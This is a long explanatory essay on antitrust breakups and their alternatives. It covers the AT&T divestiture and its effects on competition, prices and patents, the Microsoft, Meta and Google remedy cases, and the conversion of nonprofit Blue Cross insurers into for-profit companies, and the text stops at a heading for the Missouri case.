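AT&T carried out its divestiture in 16 months, while El Paso, a far smaller company, took almost ten years after the Supreme Court ordered it to divest. AT&T had agreed to the terms and had no reason to stall. It also did not have to find a buyer, because the *Modification of Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982) allowed it to give shares in the local companies to its own shareholders, who then owned the same businesses through separate companies.

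The Bell System also had what Kwoka and Valletti, in *Scrambled Eggs and Paralyzed Policy*, call "fault lines" along which a company can divide. The 22 local companies that AT&T gave up were already separate corporations with their own territories. State commissions regulated them, while the FCC regulated Long Lines. Because the two sets of regulators approved different prices, they had worked out over decades how to divide the cost of local lines between local and long-distance service. The accounts were open to dispute, but they gave the breakup a starting point. AT&T grouped the 22 companies into seven regional ones, soon known as the Baby Bells.

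Drawing the technical boundary between local and long-distance service took more work. The planners divided the local Bell companies' territory into about 160 calling areas, according to the Cato Institute's *Twisted Pair*. The local companies could carry calls within an area, and long-distance companies carried calls between areas. Equipment used for both services went to the local company if it was the main user, and the long-distance side could lease capacity on it. Until September 1987, AT&T had to give the local companies priority for any research, manufacturing or other support they needed to comply with the decree.

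The decree also required equal access: a local company had to give every long-distance company connections of the same type, quality and price as AT&T's. Customers could then choose a long-distance company and reach it without dialling an access code. The local companies had to start offering equal access by September 1984, extend it to a third of their lines a year later, and by September 1986 provide it at any exchange where a long-distance company asked for it. The decree made exceptions for small exchanges and old switches that would cost too much to convert.

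The separation was quick, but the court had to supervise the Baby Bells for years afterward. Because they still had local monopolies, the decree kept them out of long-distance service between calling areas, information services and equipment manufacturing. A company that wanted an exemption had to show there was no substantial possibility that it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the new market. The Baby Bells filed 35 to 40 such requests a year, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old, according to *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2001). Greene had to decide, for example, whether writing software for a switch counted as manufacturing. The internet raised harder questions, since a customer's local connection might lead to a computer across the country. Congress replaced the decree with new regulations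 in 1996. The Supreme Court has described divestiture as easy to administer, which fits the separation but not the supervision that followed.

### Competition, prices and service after 1984

AT&T's share of long-distance carriers' revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to 67.5 percent in 1989 and 44.5 percent in 1997, according to FCC figures that Crandall reproduces. Between 1984 and 1997, MCI's share grew from 4.5 to 19.4 percent, and the smallest carriers' share grew from under 3 to almost 20 percent. Some of this shift came from regulation. Shepherd and Graniere (1990) point out that the FCC's rules prevented AT&T from matching or undercutting many of its competitors' prices, and they expected AT&T to lose share more slowly once those rules ended.

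Long-distance prices also fell, and again competition was only one cause. Before the breakup, regulators had kept long-distance prices high to hold down local ones. Afterward, they moved more of the cost of local lines onto monthly bills, which made long-distance calls cheaper to provide. The FCC also ordered price cuts. In one case described in papers collected by the Congressional Research Service (1987), AT&T proposed to cut evening rates by 6.2 percent and the FCC made it cut them by 9.3 percent. Inflation-adjusted list prices fell until about 1991 and then levelled off, although average revenue per minute kept falling slowly as more customers joined discount plans.

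People who made few long-distance calls could easily end up paying more. Local bills rose, and customers reported less satisfaction with their service in the years after the breakup, according to the Federal Judicial Center. Many small businesses did not know about a new federal access charge that had raised their local costs since May 1984. Customers also had to deal with separate companies for services that one company used to provide. The companies argued over who owned the wiring inside a house and who should pay to convert the switches.

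The cost of the separation is hard to express as a single figure. Kwoka and Valletti (2022) note that companies choose to split off businesses almost as often as they merge, which suggests that the cost is usually bearable. But a national network with a million employees was probably harder to divide than an ordinary company. Customers also lost time, and the separation led to twelve years of disputes in Greene's court.

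The equipment market changed quickly. The Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982, but 58 percent in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. Foreign manufacturers gained too. The United States went from a $1.1 billion trade surplus in telecommunications equipment in 1978 to a $2.6 billion deficit in 1988, according to figures that Watzinger and Schnitzer quote.

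### Patents after the breakup

Many people in 1984 worried that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer tested this by examining patents that American inventors at Bell and elsewhere filed from 1970 to 1990.

They used the patent office's classification system, which sorts inventions into subclasses and then into narrower groups. If Bell had received at least five patents in a group between 1965 and 1974, they counted that group as related to telecommunications. The other groups in the same subclass served as the comparison. Within digital transmission, for example, data-switching networks counted as telecommunications and Morse code equipment did not. This gave them 232 telecommunications groups and 6,144 comparison groups in 75 subclasses. For each subclass, they calculated the effect of the breakup as

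(telecommunications patents after the breakup − telecommunications patents in 1981) − (comparison patents after the breakup − comparison patents in 1981).

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both sets equally, such as a general rise in patenting. The two sets had followed similar paths during the 1970s, which makes the comparison more believable. From 1982, when AT&T announced the settlement, to 1990, each telecommunications subclass gained an average of 14.2 extra patents a year, an increase of 19 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 7 to 31 percent). Across all 75 subclasses, that is 1,065 patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all patents granted to American inventors.

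Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how many patents Bell would have filed if it had stayed whole. They combined the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's patenting before 1982. The Bell companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this estimate, a drop of 24 percent. But they filed about 16 more a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations. Other companies more than made up for the drop in Bell's patenting, and about half of the overall increase came from companies that already held patents in the same subclass. Inventors also worked on a wider range of problems, with patents appearing in 7 percent more of the narrowest categories.

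A company can file more patents without inventing more, especially if it has new competitors to keep out. But research spending rose at the same time, from about 4 to 6 percent of sales among telecommunications companies outside Bell. New rules on software patents and data services came just before the breakup, but they explain little of the increase in patents, which was still 16 percent without the patents those rules affected. A more serious concern is that engineers may have moved into telecommunications from neighbouring fields. If so, the comparison groups lost patents because of the breakup, and the 19 percent figure is too high.

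If the estimate is roughly right, it also suggests how much harm the Bell monopoly had done before 1982. A Bell Labs engineer built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that people would make fewer calls if their calls might be recorded. The breakup could not make up for the years customers went without such products. MCI won $1.8 billion in damages in a separate suit, an award that later shrank substantially, but the decree paid customers nothing for products they had never been able to buy.

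### Would equal access have been enough?

Robert Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution, accepts that competition increased after 1984 but does not think the breakup was necessary. He wrote his 2001 paper after a judge ordered the breakup of Microsoft, and he disclosed that he had worked for the company as a consultant. He examined 336 civil monopolisation cases that the government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. Ninety-five ended with structural remedies, but only three of those broke up a single company that had neither built its position through mergers nor colluded with competitors. He studied the best-known cases in detail and found little evidence that structural remedies had lowered prices or raised output, except in AT&T's case.

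Crandall argues that even in the long-distance market, the equal-access rule produced the competition, rather than the breakup. MCI began selling long-distance service in 1974, but AT&T still had 90 percent of the market a decade later. The FCC could have required equal access during those years but did not. Crandall compares the United States with two countries that opened their long-distance markets without separating the local companies.

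| Country | Local companies separated? | Equal access? | Competitors' share of long distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, from 1984 | 35% in 1990 |
| Canada | No | Yes, soon after the market opened in 1992 | 35% in mid-1999 |
| United Kingdom | No | No | About 27% in 1998, more than a decade after the market opened |

Crandall notes that Canadian competitors took less than seven years to reach a market share that American ones reached 16 years after MCI's entry. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because for the first ten of those years the Americans had neither equal access nor a breakup. Counting from 1984, the Americans took six years, though they started with 10 percent of the market and the Canadians with almost nothing. Even a similar pace supports Crandall's argument, because Canada achieved it without a breakup. Its prices also fell faster during the 1990s.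 But Canada may have benefited from the American breakup. It opened its market after American companies had spent years learning to compete in this business, and two of the main competitors there were AT&T Canada and Sprint Canada.

Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that the FCC had tried for decades to encourage competition with conduct rules, and that the breakup increased innovation more than those rules had. This answers people who thought the old regulation was adequate, but it doesn't fully answer Crandall, because the old regulation had never included effective equal access. AT&T announced the breakup and the equal-access rule on the same day, so comparing patents before and after that day cannot separate their effects.

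The equipment figures are better evidence for the breakup. Equal access for long-distance calls would not have given a Bell-owned local company a reason to stop buying its switches from Western Electric, but a new owner had good reason to look for a better deal. Western Electric's share of purchases fell by 34 percentage points in four years. Crandall says that competition in telephones and other customer equipment was already strong before 1984, but his point doesn't cover the switches and transmission gear that the local companies bought. The FCC could also have written purchasing rules, but it would have had to judge whether each contract was fair.

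Crandall is probably right that a determined regulator could have opened the long-distance market without a breakup. But the FCC had spent much of the 1970s trying to keep MCI out of that market, and Greene could not assume that the agency would now enforce equal access against AT&T, which stood to lose from it. According to *Antitrust Divestiture in Network Industries*, Baxter thought a remedy should follow from the theory of harm. The harm here came from the local companies' incentive to favour AT&T, their owner. The breakup removed that incentive, which equal access alone would have left in place.

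The same disagreement extends to Standard Oil, which the Supreme Court broke into more than 30 companies in 1911. The new companies had the same shareholders at first, and the refiners among them were too far apart to compete much. Crandall finds that the breakup had no clear effect on oil prices. Standard's share of refining had already fallen from 82 to 64 percent between 1899 and 1911, as competitors developed new oil fields in Texas, Oklahoma and California, and it then fell only slightly faster. Watzinger and Schnitzer, however, estimate that patents in oil-related technologies rose by 15 percent compared with similar technologies. Because early patent records are incomplete, they identified the oil-related technologies from 1930s patents that mentioned oil in the title or the owner's name. That may have favoured technologies that had grown since 1911, so this result is less reliable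 than the one for Bell.

### The mergers that followed

The 1996 law let the Baby Bells back into long distance, state by state, once they met certain conditions. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that a local market should first be "irreversibly open" to competition. By early 2001 only two companies had qualified, Verizon in New York and SBC in Texas.

Bell Atlantic and SBC both grew through mergers. Bell Atlantic combined with another Baby Bell, NYNEX, and then with GTE to form Verizon, which later bought MCI. SBC, originally Southwestern Bell, bought Pacific Telesis and Ameritech. The 1982 decree had prohibited AT&T from buying back any of its local companies, but in 2005 SBC bought AT&T, its former parent, for $16 billion and took its name. It acquired BellSouth a year later. U.S. West, the remaining Baby Bell of the original seven, eventually became part of Lumen.

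If the breakup was meant to keep long-distance companies permanently independent, these mergers undid it, because AT&T and its most important challenger both became part of local telephone companies. But the mergers did not restore the Bell System. Two large companies now competed with each other and with cable and mobile networks, and neither owned Western Electric, which AT&T had voluntarily spun off as part of Lucent. A local company that merged in 2005 could not make its customers rent its phones, and it still bought from manufacturers that had entered the market in the 1980s.

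In these neighbouring markets, a temporary separation seems to have been enough, because it gave other companies time to establish themselves. Local service gives less support to the view that a temporary separation is enough. The decree left the local monopolies in place and relied on later regulation and new technology to bring in competitors. By the end of 2006, two companies owned six of the seven regional companies.

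## Microsoft, Meta and Google: why US courts have not broken up digital platforms

AT&T agreed to its breakup, but every technology company that American agencies have since tried to break up has fought the attempt, and so far none has had to split. A judge ordered the breakup of Microsoft in 2000, but an appeals court set the order aside a year later. More recently, the FTC failed to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta, and the Justice Department failed to make Google sell its Chrome browser or its advertising exchange. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three recent losses for the agencies and no wins, with trials against Amazon and Apple still ahead.

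### The Microsoft breakup order

In the mid-1990s, Windows ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers. Microsoft's executives worried about Netscape, a web browser that worked on many operating systems. If programmers began writing software for the browser, customers would have less reason to buy Windows. Microsoft built its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows, and used contracts with computer makers and internet providers to keep Netscape away from new users.

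The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that the company had illegally protected its monopoly, and on 7 June 2000 he ordered it to split in two. One company would own Windows, and the other would own Office, Internet Explorer and everything else. The government expected an independent owner of Office to sell it for rival operating systems, which would help those systems compete with Windows.

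Jackson put the order on hold during the appeal. In June 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 7–0 that Microsoft had broken the law, but it threw out the breakup. It did so because Jackson had held no hearing on the disputed facts about the remedy, had barely explained his choice, and had based it partly on findings of liability that the court rejected. The court also removed him from the case because he had secretly given interviews to reporters.

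Two of the court's instructions to the next judge in the Microsoft case still shape these cases. Before ordering a breakup, the judge should look for clear evidence that Microsoft's illegal conduct had created or preserved its monopoly. The judge should also consider whether Microsoft had grown as a single company instead of through mergers, since such a company may have no obvious parts to separate.

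The Justice Department, by then under a new administration, dropped its request for a breakup that September and settled in November. Under the settlement, Microsoft could no longer punish computer makers for installing rival software, and it had to let them hide Internet Explorer. It also had to disclose the interfaces through which its own programs worked with Windows, and license the protocols that let other companies' servers communicate with Windows computers. A technical committee monitored compliance. Nine states held out for stricter terms and mostly lost. The settlement was due to last five years, but Microsoft took so long to document the protocols that the court extended parts of it until 2011.

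People still disagree about whether these rules helped later competitors. One of the clearest examples of the rules helping is from 2007, when Google complained that Windows Vista favoured Microsoft's own desktop search, and Microsoft agreed to let users choose another program as the default. Defenders of the settlement also point out that Microsoft could have used Windows and Internet Explorer to steer people away from Google's search engine while Google was still small. Bill Gates has blamed the antitrust case for distracting Microsoft while Google was building Android.

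Skeptics reply that Windows still ran on about nine in ten personal computers when the settlement expired. Internet Explorer's share rose after the trial and fell only when Firefox, and later Chrome, offered something better. The lawsuit, the settlement and the fear of a second lawsuit all affected Microsoft at the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. The settlement probably made it riskier for Microsoft to obstruct Google, but it came too late to help Netscape. AOL bought Netscape in 1999. In 2003, Microsoft paid AOL $750 million to settle a private antitrust suit, and AOL shut down most of Netscape's browser work.

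### Meta, Instagram and WhatsApp

Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 for about $1 billion and agreed to buy WhatsApp in 2014 for about $19 billion. The FTC let both deals close, but in December 2020 it sued to undo them, arguing that Facebook had bought two companies that might have become serious competitors. Because the FTC sued for monopolisation, it had to prove both that Meta had a monopoly and that the purchases had protected that monopoly.

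Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. The FTC had sued under a statute that allows an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg therefore required proof that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, regardless of its power when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC had defined the market as services for keeping up with friends and family, in which Meta's main competitor was Snapchat. Boasberg thought the market also included TikTok and YouTube. With TikTok included, Meta's share was too small to prove a monopoly, so he never had to decide whether Instagram and WhatsApp could be separated from the company.

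TikTok did not exist when Facebook bought Instagram. It arrived in the United States in 2018 and was a major competitor by the time of the trial in 2025. Facebook and Instagram had meanwhile filled their feeds with short videos from strangers. Meta told the appeals court that posts by friends now make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's news feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026).

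Meta seems to have made this change because it was losing users' attention to TikTok, as a company with real competitors would. The change is therefore weak evidence that a company can escape a lawsuit by redesigning its product. Boasberg also had evidence of how people behaved when one of the apps was unavailable. When India banned TikTok in 2020, for example, TikTok users there spent more time on Meta's apps and YouTube.

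The ruling leaves open whether the purchases did harm between 2012 and TikTok's rise. An independent Instagram might have competed with Facebook during those years, perhaps with better privacy or fewer advertisements. The FTC had no deadline for challenging the purchases, but its delay lost it the case because it had to prove a monopoly in a market that had since changed.

The FTC has appealed, and in October 2026 it was still pressing the appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* lists the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, among the appeal's opponents. Even if the FTC wins the appeal, a judge would have to decide whether to separate businesses that Meta has owned for more than a decade.

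### Google search and the sale of Chrome

In the Google search case, the government did prove a present monopoly. Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers more than $26 billion a year to make it the default search engine. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that these agreements were illegal. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) called the default positions the most efficient way to distribute a search engine.

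The agreements closed off about half the search market to competitors, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). This mattered because search engines improve by learning what people search for and which results they choose. An engine with more users gets more data, which improves its results and brings in more users and advertising revenue. Google can then spend some of that revenue on the next round of default agreements. Google's share of US searches grew from 80 percent in 2009 to nearly 90 percent in 2020, while Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6 percent.

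The Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome, which gives Google control of one of the main places where people search. He refused in September 2025, calling a sale a "poor fit for this case", according to SBC News' *US judge imposes restrictions on Google's search business* (2025). His main reason was a principle from the Microsoft case that a more drastic remedy requires a stronger link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Mehta found that Google's agreements had "significantly contributed" to its monopoly, and that this link was stronger than the one courts had accepted in Microsoft's case. But the agreements were not the only reason for Google's dominance, and he did not think they justified forcing a sale.

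This test is hard for the government to meet. A company that breaks the law to protect a good product usually owes its position to both the product and the illegal conduct, and nobody can know how the previous decade would have gone without that conduct. Mehta recognised part of this problem when he declined to make the government calculate how much of Google's data and revenue came from the illegal agreements. He applied the stricter standard only to the larger remedy.

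Mehta also refused to ban Google from paying for default positions. He agreed that a ban might stimulate competition, and that without one, distributors would tend to stay with Google because it could pay the most. But he worried that a ban might hurt companies that depend on the payments and affect other markets, such as browsers and phones. Although he could not predict that any of this would happen, he thought the risk was reason enough to refuse. He said he would reconsider if competition did not recover.

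Instead, he banned exclusive agreements and required Google to let distributors change their default search engine every year. He also ordered several measures to help competitors catch up:

- Google must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of certain data from its search index, along with some of the data it collects from users' searches.
- For five years, it must supply competitors with search results that they can show as their own. A competitor can use these for up to 40 percent of its searches in the first year, and for a smaller share each year after that.
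- It must also supply them with text advertisements for five years, so that they can earn money while they build their own systems.

Mehta thought AI chatbots might become a real threat to Google's search business, so he extended the ban on exclusive agreements to Google's own AI products. AI companies that plan to compete in search can also qualify for Google's data. But he also used the new competition as a reason for restraint. AI companies had more money to bid for default positions than traditional search engines did, which in his view made Google's payments "more palatable" than a year earlier.

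Judge Mehta entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025, and both sides appealed. Google contests the finding that it broke the law, the data-sharing and syndication orders, and the extension of those orders to AI companies. The government's cross-appeal seeks only the payment ban, on the grounds that Mehta should have decided whether competition could recover without it before he considered harm to Google's partners. The government has not appealed the refusal to order a sale of Chrome, so that part of the case is over. In October 2026 the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

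### Google's advertising exchange

The case before Judge Leonie Brinkema concerned two Google products that website publishers use to sell advertising. DFP, a publisher ad server, decides which advertisement fills each space on a page. AdX is an exchange where advertisers bid for those spaces. Google had 91 percent of the market for publisher ad servers, and AdX kept about a fifth of what advertisers paid. In April 2025 Brinkema found that Google had monopolised both markets and illegally tied the products by requiring publishers who wanted full access to AdX to use DFP.

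In the Google ad exchange case, the government proposed a breakup in stages, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026). In September 2026, the judge rejected every structural part of the proposal but adopted most of the conduct rules that the two sides had proposed. Several of the rules refer to Prebid, open-source software that publishers use to collect bids from different exchanges.

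| | What the government wanted | What Brinkema decided |
|---|---|---|
| AdX | Sale within 12 months | Google keeps it, but it must send real-time bids to rival ad servers and work with Prebid |
| DFP's auction code | Publication within 12 months, under a neutral administrator | Google keeps the code private, but DFP must work with Prebid |
| The rest of DFP | Sale after three years if competition had not returned | No sale |
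| Bidding by Google's advertiser tools | Detailed rules against favouring its own exchange | A ban on discriminatory bidding by AdWords, its most popular tool |
| Length of supervision | At least ten years | Six years, which she can extend if Google does not comply |

The government asked for ten years of supervision according to PPC Land, or fifteen according to Montoya. Brinkema chose the term Google had requested. Montoya reports that she also rejected nearly all the proposed rules against retaliation. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance.

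She called a breakup "neither realistic nor needed", partly because of doubts about who would buy AdX. According to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, a government lawyer had conceded at the closing arguments that no one had identified a buyer. Microsoft could afford AdX, but the purchase would have needed its own antitrust review. Alphabet could in principle avoid the need for a buyer by giving shares in AdX to its own shareholders, as AT&T did with its local companies, but the new company would still need its own engineers, contracts and computer systems.

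Engineering was a serious obstacle to separating Google's ad products. Google told the court that it had merged AdX and DFP into Google Ad Manager years earlier, according to AdExchanger's trial coverage, *DOJ v. Google*. One software expert estimated that publishing DFP's auction code would take 24 months and that building tools to move publishers' data would take 18 months. But Google's engineers had studied similar changes before the trial, including shutting AdX down, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). The separation therefore seems to have been possible, though probably slower than the government hoped.

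Google also argued that a forced sale would be disproportionate because there was no illegal purchase to undo. Brinkema had not found that it broke the law by buying DoubleClick, from which it got DFP, or Admeld, another advertising company. She also accepted its argument that courts do not use divestiture to remedy illegal tying. Here again the way a company had grown counted in its favour, although Google had bought an important part of this business and then spent years integrating it.

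The government's main answer was that Google would find new ways to favour itself. Brinkema thought this came down to doubt that Google would obey her and "an unrealistic desire for certainty" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ad Tech Monopoly Remedies Requires Behavioral Changes With Oversight*). She agreed with the government that a remedy should aim to end the monopolies, but she expected the conduct rules to be enough.

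That result is not yet final. Brinkema gave the parties until 2 October to propose a final judgment, and most of its terms will apply 60 days after she enters it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* (2026). In September, the Department of Justice called the ruling a significant victory but said it was still considering its options. Google has said since 2025 that it intends to appeal the finding that it broke the law.

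### Conduct rules or a sale

Critics of the ruling start with Google's record. Montoya notes that when Google gave up one unfair practice, it often introduced another with a similar effect, and that it had broken remedies imposed in other countries. In a recent example reported by PPC Land, a Swedish court ordered Google in July 2026 to pay damages to Klarna, a payments company that also owns a price-comparison service. The European Commission had ordered Google in 2017 to stop favouring its own shopping service, but the Swedish court found that Google's changes had never ended the abuse. The Commission has also concluded that Google altered its advertising practices to avoid detection while keeping their effects.

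If Google still has an incentive to favour its own exchange, AdX, the tools outside the new rules are an obvious way to do it. Brinkema exempted DV360, the tool that large advertisers use, from the data-sharing and interoperability orders. Index Exchange, a competitor of AdX, alleges that from 2017 Google used DV360 to cut bids on rival exchanges by as much as 90 percent while bidding in full on its own. Brinkema did have a reason to be cautious, since she had not found Google's advertiser tools illegal.

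Defenders of conduct rules say the rules can take effect sooner than a breakup. Google's lawyer estimated that the company could put its proposals into effect within 12 to 18 months, whereas a divestiture might have taken three to five years. Even PubMatic, which competes with AdX and is suing Google for damages, expects the rules to provide "a more expeditious path", according to AdExchanger's *Google Won't Have To Break Up Its Ad Tech Business*. Google had already made some changes before the ruling. In December 2025 it dropped rules that had stopped publishers from setting different minimum prices for different bidders.

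Companies can appeal conduct rules as well as forced sales, which weakens the argument for choosing conduct rules to avoid delay. Google has appealed Mehta's data-sharing order, and the case is still before the appeals court a year after the judgment. Conduct rules probably still have an advantage, because a court is more likely to suspend a forced sale during an appeal, but that advantage may be smaller than Brinkema expected.

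The other main defence is that the integrated system is useful. Google told the court that a failed separation could threaten small publishers such as WikiHow, and that the large publishers who testified had not addressed this concern. Many small publishers use DFP for free, and a new owner might charge for it. The government could reply that Google can afford to offer a free ad server because it earns money from AdX. Publishers as a group may therefore be paying for the server through the exchange's fees, which the ruling leaves unchanged.

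Conduct rules also require judges to do more of a regulator's work. *Behavioral Antitrust Realism*, an article in the *University of Chicago Business Law Review*, argues that Mehta's decision turns judges into "quasi-regulators" who must monitor compliance and its effects on competition. A structural remedy does not always avoid this work. Greene spent twelve years on similar work after he approved the Bell breakup, though the companies at least no longer had a common owner.

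None of these remedies compensates publishers or competitors for past losses. Private lawsuits may do so, which means Google may eventually pay large damages and still own AdX. In October 2025 a federal court in New York ruled that plaintiffs there could rely on Brinkema's findings instead of proving Google's conduct again, though they still have to show how much it cost them. Several rival exchanges and publishers have sued, including Teads, an advertising company that says Google diverted 6.88 trillion advertising impressions from competing exchanges.

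### Do fast-moving markets make breakups pointless?

The judges in the Microsoft appeal noted in 2001 that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". They thought that by the time a court decided a case, the companies and products might have changed so much that any remedy would be hard to design. Brinkema similarly worried about starting a long breakup of AdX in the face of "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI", as quoted by TechSpot.

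If she is right, a breakup might impose large costs to fix a market that hardly matters by the time the breakup is complete. Advertising has been moving from websites to streaming services, shops' own websites and apps. Google's revenue from ads on other companies' sites and apps fell by 4 percent in the year to early 2026, to just under $7 billion a quarter. PPC Land attributes the fall to shifts in traffic.

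A shrinking market can still have a monopolist. If people get answers from a chatbot instead of visiting websites, publishers will have less advertising space to sell, but they will not necessarily have more exchanges to choose from. They may also have less money to spend on switching. Conduct rules can become outdated too, probably faster than a change of ownership. An order specifying how AdX sends bids to Prebid depends on how auctions work today, whereas an independent AdX would have no reason to favour Google under any auction design.

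The argument is much better supported in Meta's case, where the change had already happened and Boasberg could examine evidence about how people used the apps. Brinkema was forecasting, and she acknowledged that AI had so far changed advertising technology less than search. Even in search, where Mehta had more evidence, Montoya thinks events since Mehta's ruling count against the argument. The government argues in its appeal that new AI products may give competitors their best chance in years, but that this chance could disappear if Google uses its monopoly profits to secure the same advantages in the new market.

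Microsoft's history partly supports both sides. The web and smartphones made Windows less important without a breakup, but this took about a decade, and a court supervised Microsoft for much of that time. This shift also helped Google become dominant in search, where Mehta found that, "[l]ike Microsoft before it", the company had shut competitors out of the best ways to reach customers.

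## Nonprofit health insurers and hospitals turned into businesses

In the antitrust cases, judges had to decide whether a company should lose property that belonged to its shareholders. A nonprofit health insurer has no shareholders, so when its managers turn it into a business, state officials can start with the simpler question of what happened to the charity's property. During the 1990s several American states approved such changes without asking that question. Some of them later reconsidered and recovered sums ranging from $28 million to $3.2 billion, but none of the insurers became a nonprofit again.

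### Charitable assets

Directors can sell a nonprofit's business, but the proceeds must still serve its charitable purpose. If that purpose is no longer practical, courts redirect the assets to the closest one under a doctrine called cy pres, a Norman French phrase that Governing's *Stinging the Blues* translates as "as close as possible". For health insurers, this has usually meant putting the money into a new foundation that pays for the care of people without insurance.

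A converting nonprofit has to leave its full value to charity. That value is what a buyer would pay for the whole business, which is normally much more than its cash reserves. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets of Blue Cross and Blue Shield* (2004), a state-by-state record by an advocacy group, counts the brand, contracts with doctors and hospitals, and subscriber lists among an insurer's important assets.

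The state attorney general enforces these duties because hardly anyone else can. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used the same power when they reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. Anthony Sarkis, who had bought coverage from Missouri's Blue Cross plan and its predecessors since 1959, sued for a share of the plan's assets for its customers. In *Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Missouri v. Nixon* (2002), the Missouri Court of Appeals held that he had no right to bring the claim. Only a director, a voting member or the attorney general could challenge the board's actions, and the board had abolished all memberships in 1995.

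Much therefore depends on one official. Connecticut's attorney general stepped aside from a Blue Cross case because the insurer had helped his office sue tobacco companies, and the state had to appoint a substitute. Insurance commissioners also review conversions, but they worry mainly about whether an insurer can pay its claims, and a large gift to charity leaves less money for that.

The insurers usually replied that they had never been charities. Hospitals and doctors had founded the Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans in the 1930s, and for decades the plans accepted anyone who applied and charged everyone in an area the same premium. In return they got tax breaks and, in some states, lower hospital rates. But subscribers had paid for everything through their premiums, so the insurers argued that any surplus belonged to the subscribers. Several plans had become mutual companies, which policyholders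 own. Congress had taken away most of the plans' federal tax exemption in 1986, and by the 1990s most plans competed for healthy customers much as commercial insurers did.

Courts mostly sided with the states. A Missouri judge noted that the Kansas City plan had enjoyed the tax treatment and reputation of a public charity for more than 50 years. A Kansas judge concluded more narrowly that the state's plan had held charitable assets only from the early 1940s until 1969, when the legislature repealed the laws under which the plan was set up. The plan then paid $75 million to settle. The Kansas approach is harder to apply because it requires separating old wealth from new, but it takes better account of how much these insurers had changed.

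### Blue Cross of California

Blue Cross of California began as a nonprofit in 1937 and nearly became insolvent in the late 1980s. Its chief executive, Leonard Schaeffer, cut the staff by about 40 percent and made it profitable again. He then wanted to raise money from investors, but a nonprofit can't sell shares. In 1992 Blue Cross put its most profitable operations into a new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks. The state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, approved this in January 1993 without requiring Blue Cross to give anything to charity. WellPoint sold about a fifth of its shares to the public that month and raised $517 million, according to the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*.

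California already required a converting nonprofit to give up its full value. But Blue Cross remained a nonprofit. It owned 80 percent of WellPoint and controlled nearly all the votes, and state law did not cover what it owed in that situation. Critics called this a loophole and pointed out that Blue Cross executives who sat on WellPoint's board could profit from stock options.

In April 1993 state legislators took up a bill that would have charged Blue Cross retroactively. The California Medical Association suggested $500 million. A lawyer for the legislature's judiciary committee suggested a reasonable share of $2.6 billion, his estimate of WellPoint's stock market value. Blue Cross offered $5 million a year for 20 years. That summer the two sides settled on a single payment of $100 million and an extra $5 million a year in charitable giving, and the legislators let the bill die.

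The settlement lasted only a few months. Gary Mendoza took over the Department of Corporations in August 1993, and in December he told Blue Cross that the amount was too small. For comparison, when Health Net, another California insurer, converted in 1992, it had to give a foundation $300 million and 80 percent of its stock, and Blue Cross was nearly ten times larger. In April 1994 Mendoza asked for at least $100 million that year and 40 percent of Blue Cross's WellPoint shares. Blue Cross offered $125 million and a 12 percent stake in WellPoint, and said that no statute entitled him to the shares. Mendoza threatened enforcement action.

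A rule change by the national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, a private body, helped to end the dispute. Until May 1994, the association did not let a for-profit company hold the main licence to the Blue Cross name in its area, so Blue Cross of California would have lost its brand if it had fully converted before then. That September, the insurer proposed to become a for-profit company and give everything it owned to two foundations.

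The two sides argued for another 20 months about price and control. Blue Cross wanted to value WellPoint by its share price, which was about $27. Mendoza's department wanted to see what buyers would offer. Blue Shield of California, a competitor, bid $4.5 billion and then $4.8 billion, but WellPoint turned it down. Mendoza also thought WellPoint's board would have too much influence over the foundations, so he insisted on changes to their boards and a ban on political activity.

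The conversion took effect in May 1996. The foundations received 80 percent of WellPoint's shares and some cash, worth $3.2 billion in total, 32 times what legislators had accepted three years earlier. Even this may have been less than full value. The shares alone would have brought in about $3.8 billion if Blue Shield had completed its purchase at $4.8 billion, though nobody can know whether it would have.

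Mendoza could recover so much because the nonprofit, Blue Cross, still owned four-fifths of WellPoint. He needed to move only one block of shares and did not have to take anything from the investors who had bought the rest. Those investors also did well. Governing reports that WellPoint's share price had tripled a few years after the conversion.

### Blue Cross of Missouri

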